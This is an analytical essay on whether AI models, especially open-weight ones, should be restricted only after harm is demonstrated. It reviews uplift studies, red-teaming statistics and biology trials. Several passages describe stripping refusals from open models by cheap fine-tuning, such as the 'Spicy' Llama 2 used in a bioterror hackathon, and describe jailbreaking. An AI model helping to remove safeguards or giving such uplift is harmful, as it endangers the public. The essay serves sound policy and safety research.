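# Demands for demonstrated real-world harm before restricting AI models

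## The demand for demonstrated harm, and what can count as evidence

When governments and AI companies decide who may use a new AI model and on what terms, one common position is that the model should stay available until somebody produces evidence that it does harm. Demonstrated harm can mean a measured increase in what malicious people can do with the model, or observed misuse, but not a prediction. People make this demand in arguments about fraud, fake sexual images and hacking. It is hardest to meet for catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure, because such events are too rare to leave a useful record.

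A restriction is a binding limit on releasing, offering or using a model, ranging from a licence requirement to a ban. Rules that only require testing a model or disclosing the results are not restrictions, and some firm opponents of restriction accept them.

### Open weights and the problem of timing

Most of the debate is about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, who can monitor how people use it, block accounts or withdraw the model. "Open source" is usually the wrong name for open weights, since most developers who publish weights don't publish the training data and code.

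The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, stresses that nobody can undo an open release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person will find another. Users can also train the model further on examples they choose (fine-tuning) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this irreversibility a defining feature of open-weight risk and concludes that developers should set more cautious triggers for evaluating such models before release. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

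The timing of evidence matters much more for open-weight models. A government that waits for proof of harm can still restrict a closed model once it has that proof, but by then it may be too late to withdraw an open one.

### Ruling danger in, or ruling it out

Under a rule-in standard, a model counts as safe enough to release until evidence shows that it is dangerous. Under a rule-out standard, it counts as possibly dangerous until evidence shows that it is not. The two standards give different answers only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it normally is for a new model.

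Some companies already apply rule-out reasoning to their own products. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons. The company added stronger safeguards anyway, as Bengio and colleagues recount, because it could not rule out that further testing would establish this. *Affirmative safety* (2024) finds that in other high-risk industries the burden of proof already lies with the manufacturer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) apply the same rule to open weights, arguing that developers should release a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. They add that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

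A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma."

### The case for openness by default

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, is probably the best statement of the rule-in position. Ben Brooks, who wrote it, is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion.

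Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and to restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. They should decide what is unacceptable by weighing "proven risks" against the benefits lost by restricting the model. He assesses risk by its probability, its consequences, and how much confidence the estimates of each deserve. He thinks an estimate below some minimum level of confidence should not support a restriction at all. He argues that people would not accept limits on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm, and that AI is becoming the same sort of necessity.

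He concedes that open models are easier to misuse, that their developers see little of what happens to them, and that they may be impossible to recall. He also concedes that closed developers' controls measurably lower some risks. But the developer is only one of several parties who can stop an attack. Banks block payments, security firms patch software, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse an order. A policy that relies on restricting access to the model leaves out these other defenses.

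He weighs this against the drawbacks of a restriction. If only closed models are allowed at the frontier, he argues, every business and public agency will depend on a few firms for tools it can't inspect, adapt or run privately, which he calls "digital feudalism". By his count, developers had already shared about 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Liability and licensing rules would also burden developers of open models more, he says, because they can't promise how strangers will use a model that is out of their custody.

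Brooks would still require developers, if necessary, to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testing bodies in the United States or Britain, and document a considered decision to release. He also accepts limits on technology that has no plausible use except unlawful misuse. The evaluation requirement makes his position a good deal stronger than a simple demand for proof, because developers would have to help pay for evidence that might count against them.

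Brooks's argument is weakest in its use of the word "confidence". Brooks cites wide disagreement among experts as a reason not to act, but disagreement doesn't show that the risk is low. Suppose half of a field puts the chance of some disaster at 10 percent and the other half at 0.1 percent. Nobody should be confident in either figure, but someone with no reason to prefer one should use the average, about 5 percent. Brooks could reply that anyone can produce an alarming, shaky estimate about almost any technology, while restricting it has real drawbacks from the first day. That reply is fair where the harm is moderate, but less persuasive where a 5 percent chance would be intolerable. The essay also gives no figure for the minimum confidence it requires.

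It also depends on the premise that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which can go out of date. Six months later, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on biological and chemical weapons mixed. Some newer studies suggested that models help substantially more than the internet alone, but larger studies were still needed to confirm this.

### Uplift, misuse, and whether a restriction would work

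People who ask for "evidence of harm" may want any of three things, and an argument that supplies one can leave the others untouched.

People who demand demonstrated harm may want evidence of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use (the baseline). The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, describes a typical measurement in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, in which one group attempts steps of a laboratory protocol with a model and another attempts them with web search only. The gap between the groups indicates the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, such as search engines or models already in circulation. Sceptics of AI biological risk press this demand hardest, arguing that the dangerous information is already in libraries and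 online.

Whether a model appears to add risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Researchers have built a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, and Tech Brew (2024) reported on a Stanford paper in *Science* that compared open models with closed ones, which is a different comparison from models against search engines. If the baseline is last month's best open model, almost any new release looks harmless. Yet ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 7 percent over the previous release would together nearly double it, even though no single increase would look alarming. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this danger "risk creep", though it also notes that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead.

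Others want evidence of misuse, meaning that real people have used a model to do harm or tried to. Some legislators ask for this, and calls for "evidence-based" policy recurred throughout the debate over California's 2024 AI safety bill, which was vetoed. Misuse and uplift can easily occur without each other. A fraudster may use a model to write letters he could have written himself, and a model may give large uplift in a laboratory before any criminal has thought of trying it.

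The last kind of evidence would show that the restriction would help. Open-weight developers and their investors, whose dispute with advocates of limits led to an industry letter in July 2026, have the most reason to raise this issue. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Brooks argued that if the United States "pulls up the drawbridge", China and other countries will fill the gap. This argument would hold even if the harm were fully demonstrated, because a ban in one country does little if the same ability can be downloaded from another. The argument is also about as hard to prove as the harm, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

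When these demands aren't kept separate, the standard of evidence can keep shifting. Someone shown a positive uplift study can ask why there have been no attacks. After an attack, they can ask whether the attacker needed the model, and then whether a ban would have kept it from him. Each question is reasonable, but anyone who wants to be open to persuasion should say in advance which answer would be enough. Advocates of restriction have a similar habit of citing a high test score as if it were a record of misuse.

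The groups that make these demands share two reasons. First, they worry about the harm that excessive caution can do. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes this case in terms of democracy, arguing that training a frontier model now costs billions, universities can barely take part, and power is gathering in a few organisations without anyone having planned it. Second, they remember earlier warnings about harms that never happened.

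### GPT-2 as a failed alarm

The alarm that people cite most was over GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but, fearing misuse, published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains the stages as a way to gain time to weigh risks and benefits between releases. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change the plan. The last step was therefore close to a rule-in test, in which OpenAI would publish the model unless somebody found harm.

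When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the previous version's 6.72. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that it could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but this was a research demonstration, not a case of actual misuse. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, several outsiders had meanwhile replicated the withheld model in whole or in part, and one of them had announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

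Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach as practice for when the stakes are higher, arguing that a field without historical examples has to create some.

The case is weaker evidence of a false alarm than its reputation suggests. The delay lasted nine months, and at the end of it OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. It also predicted that misuse would become more likely as the generated text became more reliable and coherent. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though still poorly quantified. The episode does support doubts about whether restrictions work, because one company's restraint gained only a few months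 and other people had the model anyway.

### Eight kinds of evidence

Evidence about misuse ranges from theoretical reasoning to forensic findings. The table illustrates this range with a single case involving Heron, a hypothetical open-weight model. The feared harm is that a criminal with little training will use Heron to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom.

| Kind of evidence | Invented example | What it can show | Standard weakness |
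|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility argument | Heron writes working code, ransomware is code, and hospitals run old software | A route to harm exists on paper | Nobody has tried the steps, and most technologies invite a similar story |
| Expert forecast | Thirty security specialists give a median 15% chance of such an attack within two years | How informed people weigh the whole route, motives and defences included | Few past cases exist to check the forecasters against |
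| Capability benchmark | Heron solves 70 of 100 set intrusion puzzles | The model can do some of the component tasks | No human user and no real target |
| Red-team exercise | Five professionals strip out Heron's refusals and break into a replica hospital network within a week | Skilled people who try hard can get harmful help | No comparison group, so their own skill may explain the result |
| Controlled uplift trial | 18 of 100 students with Heron break into the replica; 9 of 100 with web search do | Access to the model changes what people achieve | Stand-in attackers, stand-in tasks, a short time |
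| Detected attempt | Police seize a laptop that holds a half-finished plan, written with Heron, against a named hospital | A real person with real intent turned to the model | The plan may have been hopeless, and nobody counts the attempts that go undetected |
| Incident in which AI was used | A hospital loses its records for three days; the attacker's files show that Heron wrote the ransom note and some of the code | Real harm occurred with the model in the chain | The attacker might have managed without it |
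| Incident in which AI made the difference | The attacker had failed twice alone and succeeded after Heron found his mistakes | Harm that would otherwise not have happened | It depends on a reconstruction of events, and it arrives after the damage |

Risk modellers try to make the upper rows of the table less subjective by putting numbers on each step of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the harm expected without AI from the harm AI would add, and applies this method to cyberattacks and biology. It finds the evidence on biology too limited to support a numerical limit. That finding supports Brooks's complaint about low-confidence estimates, but it equally undermines any claim to have calculated that the biological risk is negligible.

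Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks that anyone can easily rerun on each new model. They are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that current practice readily demonstrates that a model has a capability but rarely gives rigorous evidence that it lacks one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful answers, should lower the odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one test prompt in a thousand, and an acceptable model to one in two thousand. The dangerous model has about a 59 percent chance of a clean result on 520 prompts, and the acceptable one about 77 percent. The ratio is 0.77, so a clean result should lower the odds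 that the model is dangerous by less than a quarter. At ten times those rates, one in a hundred against one in two hundred, the same result lowers the odds about fourteenfold. Testers can therefore get strong evidence against frequent failures with modest effort, but rare failures require far more prompts. If the acceptable rate is again half the dangerous one, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds when the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that the rate for any particular weapons category is that low, only that current evidence doesn't exclude it.

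A rule-in standard treats "the tests found nothing" as permission to go ahead. That result can be good evidence that a model doesn't cause common harms, but it may be hardly any evidence that the model has no rare failures. A determined attacker will also keep rephrasing a question until something works, which a benchmark doesn't do.

Red-teamers behave more like attackers. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, and with an open model they can retrain the safeguards away. By Kaur's mathematics, red-teaming can provide much stronger evidence than benchmark prompts if it succeeds more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. If a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 benchmark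 prompts at the one-in-a-thousand rate. If it would succeed against 90 percent of both, its outcome provides no evidence. The success rates that red-teamers tend to publish don't show which kind of campaign they ran.

An uplift trial adds the comparison group. Because people are randomly assigned to the model or the baseline, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the model. In the Heron trial, the success rate was 18 percent in the model group, double the 9 percent in the baseline group. But with 100 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 18 percentage points. By the usual convention this is a null result, meaning that the difference is not statistically significant, but it would be a serious mistake to report it as a finding that Heron gives no help.

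Trials of this size are ordinary. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and the median study in their sample had 110 participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) would nonetheless tighten the significance threshold for new causal claims from the customary 5 percent to 0.5 percent. This is sensible science because it guards against flukes. But unless the trials also grow, more real effects will go undetected, and a government that restricts models only on a significant result will be basing its safety policy on a statistical convention. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal significance testing for uplift studies. It favours a rich description of how the model changes what people do,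 partly because regulators don't currently face a single "go/no-go" decision, though the demand for demonstrated harm creates one.

### Why the table is not a ranking

The table's rows only partly run from weaker to stronger evidence. An actual attack settles doubts about motive and opportunity that no benchmark can address, but controlled trials and incidents each provide strong evidence where the other is weak.

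Trials provide strong evidence about cause, but they aren't very realistic. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit students or professionals. The law and the danger of publishing the results also mostly prevent them from having participants work on weapons, so they usually substitute harmless procedures that demand similar skills, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described other problems. A study has to pick one route to the harm, so a null result doesn't rule out the others. Members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured effect. The company may update the model during the study. This kind of interference is more common in longer studies and more natural settings, so making a trial more realistic tends to make its evidence about cause less certain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release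 Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that results depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks, and that decision-makers often rely on them without knowing where those assumptions fail.

One interviewee distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they will use the same model after several years of practice, two questions that readers of a trial often confuse. The difference may not matter much for a closed model, because the developer can retire it, but an open-weight model will still be available when its users have become more skilled.

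An incident involves a real attacker, a real victim and the defences actually in place. It has no control group, so investigators can establish that the attacker used a model, but not directly what he would have done without one. Incident reports also describe past events, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes reports of AI incidents as too scarce for robust quantitative analysis and not necessarily informative about newer models.

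Misuse is also easier to detect in some models than in others. A company that runs a closed model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source once the weights are released. If a closed model and an open-weight model have the same abilities and the same criminal users, the closed one will therefore tend to have more detected attempts. Restrictions based on observed misuse will fall more heavily on the developers who look for it.

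Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies of different designs that reach the same conclusion. Incidents need that support too, as the last row of the table shows. The investigators of the Heron attack say the criminal could not have done it alone, citing his two earlier failures, but he might have succeeded on the third try anyway. The trial helps in judging that possibility, because untrained people with only web search succeeded 9 times in 100.

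## Whether AI models add anything to what is already online: five biology studies

Sceptics of AI biological risk point out that journals already print laboratory methods, databases hold the genetic sequences of viruses, and search engines index both. If a chatbot only repeats this material, they argue, restricting it protects nobody. Researchers can test this claim about uplift, and five studies published between June 2023 and February 2026 are relevant to it. The two that caused alarm in 2023 had no comparison group that used only the internet.

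### The alarms of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ("Dual-use" technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends.) Three groups of three or four people with no technical background in the life sciences spent an hour asking chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions, and they also had GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open models. By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses and directed the groups to published methods and commercial services.

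Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. They admitted that no chatbot could yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. They called their work a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it isn't clear what they learned from a chatbot.

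Four months later, some of the same researchers ran a hackathon, which Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, posed as bioterrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because most people today have some immunity to it. Participants questioned two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. One had Meta's safety training, and outside developers had fine-tuned the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to stop refusing, at a cost of about $200.

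Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the Spicy version almost always tried to help. No participant gathered everything needed to obtain the virus within one to three hours, though one came very close. Gopal and colleagues then asked the Spicy model for the pieces participants had missed and found it could supply each of them if the user knew what to ask.

The hackathon is good evidence that anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model. But both arms of the comparison had a model, and participants also searched the web, so the hackathon couldn't show how much the Spicy model added to a search engine.

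### "Just google it"

The best-known critique of this gap is *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the anonymous blogger 1a3orn. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that several AI researchers had shared it. 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a Center for the Governance of AI policy paper that argued some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source. The best evidence 1a3orn found was statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest of the evidence ultimately relied on the MIT classroom exercise.

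1a3orn proposed two tests that any case for banning open models on these grounds should pass. The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, which is the idea of marginal risk applied to information. The "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Neither 2023 study could have met the first test, because neither had a group that tried the same task with Google. 1a3orn argued that an experiment isn't evidence of danger if it couldn't have produced a reassuring result.

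1a3orn also ran a few searches and concluded that most of the alarming material in the classroom exercise was very easy to find. That isn't a controlled comparison either, because someone who has just read what the chatbots told the students already knows what to search for.

Gopal and colleagues had tried to answer the objection in their paper. They argued that models make it easier to understand a complex subject and judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people attempt more when a task looks easy. They didn't claim that models provide information nobody could find elsewhere. 1a3orn responded by rewriting their paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs", which turned it into an argument for outlawing search engines. The parody undermines the idea that convenience alone justifies a restriction, but it doesn't show that the convenience is small. Search engines surely made dangerous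 knowledge easier to find than it had been in printed journals, and societies accepted this because search is so useful.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with authors on both studies, agreed with the critics that neither paper showed that current models increase the risk, and wanted the hackathon repeated with a group that had no model. Other commenters said that the serious worry had always been about future models. One compared the situation with programming, where somebody can spend hours learning from websites how to build a web application, or ask ChatGPT to build it. The argument is reasonable, but as 1a3orn pointed out, one to three hours with Llama 2 does little to support it.

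### Two controlled studies and two null results

In January 2024 two organisations published studies with the missing control group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise at RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult and a private military company, in four scenarios. In each scenario one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

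Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores using a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that scores well on one but very badly on the other. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with models averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. No plan was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues also read the chat logs and found that the models' troubling answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet", which directly supports the sceptics' claim.

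The support is thin, though, because the control group had only four teams. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have improved the plans by most of a point without the study detecting it. In these 2023 tests, the make-up of a team also mattered more than whether it had a model. An extra team of jailbreaking specialists earned the highest score, 5.24, although fewer experts judged its plan and the plan did not go through the formal review that lowered the other scores. Its members succeeded on the biology mainly by reading the scientific literature diligently, not by using the model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last, even though they had a model.

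One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The lack of a measured effect with that model is therefore weak evidence about how much an open-weight model would help after someone has removed its refusals.

OpenAI partly dealt with that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study gave written tasks on five stages of creating a biological threat to 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version. Graders didn't know which answers came from participants with GPT-4.

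With GPT-4, accuracy on a ten-point scale rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift". Neither difference was statistically significant, but that result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. A study that runs many tests will probably get some positive results by luck, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each one. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also said that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, and that in this field missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

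Some of the study's results did support the sceptics. Gopal and colleagues had argued that models make the work easier, but OpenAI's participants were no faster with GPT-4 and didn't rate the tasks as easier. Participants also found step-by-step material on dangerous pathogens online more easily than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI concluded that access to a laboratory, or expertise in fields such as virology, was more likely to be the bottleneck than information.

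Both studies are dated because they tested models from 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its reasoning model o3 to reach the high-risk level for biology in its own safety framework. The company was especially concerned about users with little scientific expertise. OpenAI had published one of the sceptics' two best null results, but in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* it said that it would not "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

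### The 2026 result

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer comparison with newer models. It covered eight sets of "in silico" (computer-based) biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered six sets of questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical training and could program but were novices in biology, did two sets of long coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models.

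The internet-only participants had to avoid even Google's AI summaries. The others could combine several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. Even at the bottom of the interval, it would more than double. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table gives mean scores, from 0 to 1, on a selection of tasks.

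| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting) | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| A coding task on gene fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | No baseline |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | No baseline |

Experts had tried four of the task sets using the internet but no models, and the novices with models outscored them on three. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 0.325 and the novices 0.253. The novices' wins are less impressive than they sound, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices could take up to an hour and a half.

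The comparison between the two groups of novices doesn't have this flaw, since both had the same limits. As the hours passed, the scores of novices with models rose on most task sets, while those of the internet-only novices hardly moved. This is some evidence against the idea that people with a little more patience can get the same help from the internet.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people produced all the answers on six of the eight task sets, and some participants had evaluated language models before. All participants knew which condition they were in. Most of those answering the written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for accuracy, so some may have given up sooner when they had only a search engine. These problems could have inflated the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

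A novice can also score well on a test by copying a model's answers. On many of the task sets, the models did better alone than with a novice using them. In molecular biology, for example, a model alone scored 0.492, almost twice the score of novices with access to models. Much of the uplift may therefore be the model's own competence, which the novice passed on without understanding it. This lack of understanding would make little difference to a criminal who only needs the right answer, until they had to act on it. The scores also suggest that the novices left much of the models' help unused, and that more practised users would gain more from the same models.

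### Public information and usable information

"It's already online" can mean that the information is public somewhere, or that a novice could find it, tell reliable sources from bad ones, combine them coherently, and work out why a step failed. The first claim may be true even if the second is false. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) made a similar distinction before any controlled study had appeared. Unlike a search engine, a language model can draw many sources together, adjust an explanation to a non-expert, and raise points that the user didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink left open whether the models of 2023 taught such subjects better than search did.

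Zhang and colleagues' result refutes the claim that novices with the internet can do as well on such tasks as novices with models. 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution is a fair standard here, because it treats another source as a substitute if switching to it involves "only a little inconvenience". Novices with ordinary search and up to an hour and a half per question scored 0.051 on the virology test, which is much more than a little inconvenience. The study did not test whether any model supplied a fact missing from the public record, so the narrow claim that the information is public still stands, but it doesn't support the conclusion that sceptics draw from it.

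It is less clear which part of the work the models helped with. They gave no advantage on only one task set, Long-Form Virology, which was also the only one for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of a model's value lies in finding the right source. But this is weak evidence, because it is a single unusual result and the researchers had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for that task.

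Their analysis of participants' written answers suggests otherwise. They estimated that access to models raised the share of answers containing a major correction by 37 percentage points, and found no significant change in independent research. They suggest that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does. The interval around the estimate is very wide, from about 6 to 67 points. The analysis also relied on labels from language models, which recorded a refusal by an AI model for 22 percent of participants in the condition without AI models. A study that gave every participant the key papers for every task would test this better.

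The same caution applies to the finding on safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, but some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Still, the main models in the study were closed ones with their safeguards in place, and novices got a great deal of help from them. The result is therefore evidence about capable models in general, not an argument against open weights specifically.

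Some defenders of open models had expected this. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* who favours open source called the claim that AI isn't useful for making biological weapons "ultimately a losing argument", because AI is becoming useful for almost everything. Paper and electric light are also useful in a weapons laboratory, and nobody would ban them. The commenter wanted to know whether AI helps more with weapons than with other work. Another replied that the comparison should be between how much AI helps attack and how much it helps defence. None of the five studies made either comparison.

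### What a computer test cannot settle

None of the five studies refutes the Blocker Principle. 1a3orn compared biological weapons with atomic bombs, for which the physics is in textbooks and the real obstacle is getting refined uranium. In October 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, judged that most would-be users of AI in biotechnology will be short of materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may also be lowering the tacit knowledge barrier. Their data can't show this because nobody in the study did any laboratory work, and they call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

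1a3orn argues that if information makes up only 0.1 percent of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1 percent of it. That would be right if difficulties added up, like hours of work, but an attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of getting the plan right and a 1 percent chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 1 in 2,000. If a model raises the first figure to 17 percent and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance more than triples, to about 1 in 590, even though the laboratory work is still by far the harder part.

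This calculation assumes that the two chances are independent, but they may well not be. People who are good at laboratory work have usually studied biology and can search the literature without help. If the novices who gain most from a model on written tasks are the same people who would fail in the laboratory, the overall risk may hardly change. Only an experiment with real laboratory work can show how far that is true. Hong and colleagues ran one in 2025 and found no significant uplift.

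## The 2025 laboratory trial that found no significant uplift

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with the physical work of biology, giving 153 of them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices with models were no more likely to complete the work than those without. The trial is the best evidence on the question because earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had no more than ten participants.

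### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone had taken a four-hour course in using language models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries on search pages. Four people in that group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

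The models ran without safety classifiers, filters that companies add to catch dangerous requests. Refusals are therefore much less likely to explain a weak result here than in the RAND exercise, where one model's refusals led its users to return to Google.

Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The organisers gave participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and the inventory included materials that were useless for the tasks. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

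Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, putting their main measure on record before it began so that they couldn't pick whichever measure looked best afterwards. That measure was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. After the study, the researchers lowered the threshold for the virus task because participants had been given too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, the consortium of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

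### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without. The table shows the success rates for each task, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet plus models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
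| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit from models. This makes a benefit easier to detect, so an overly strict test can't explain the null result.

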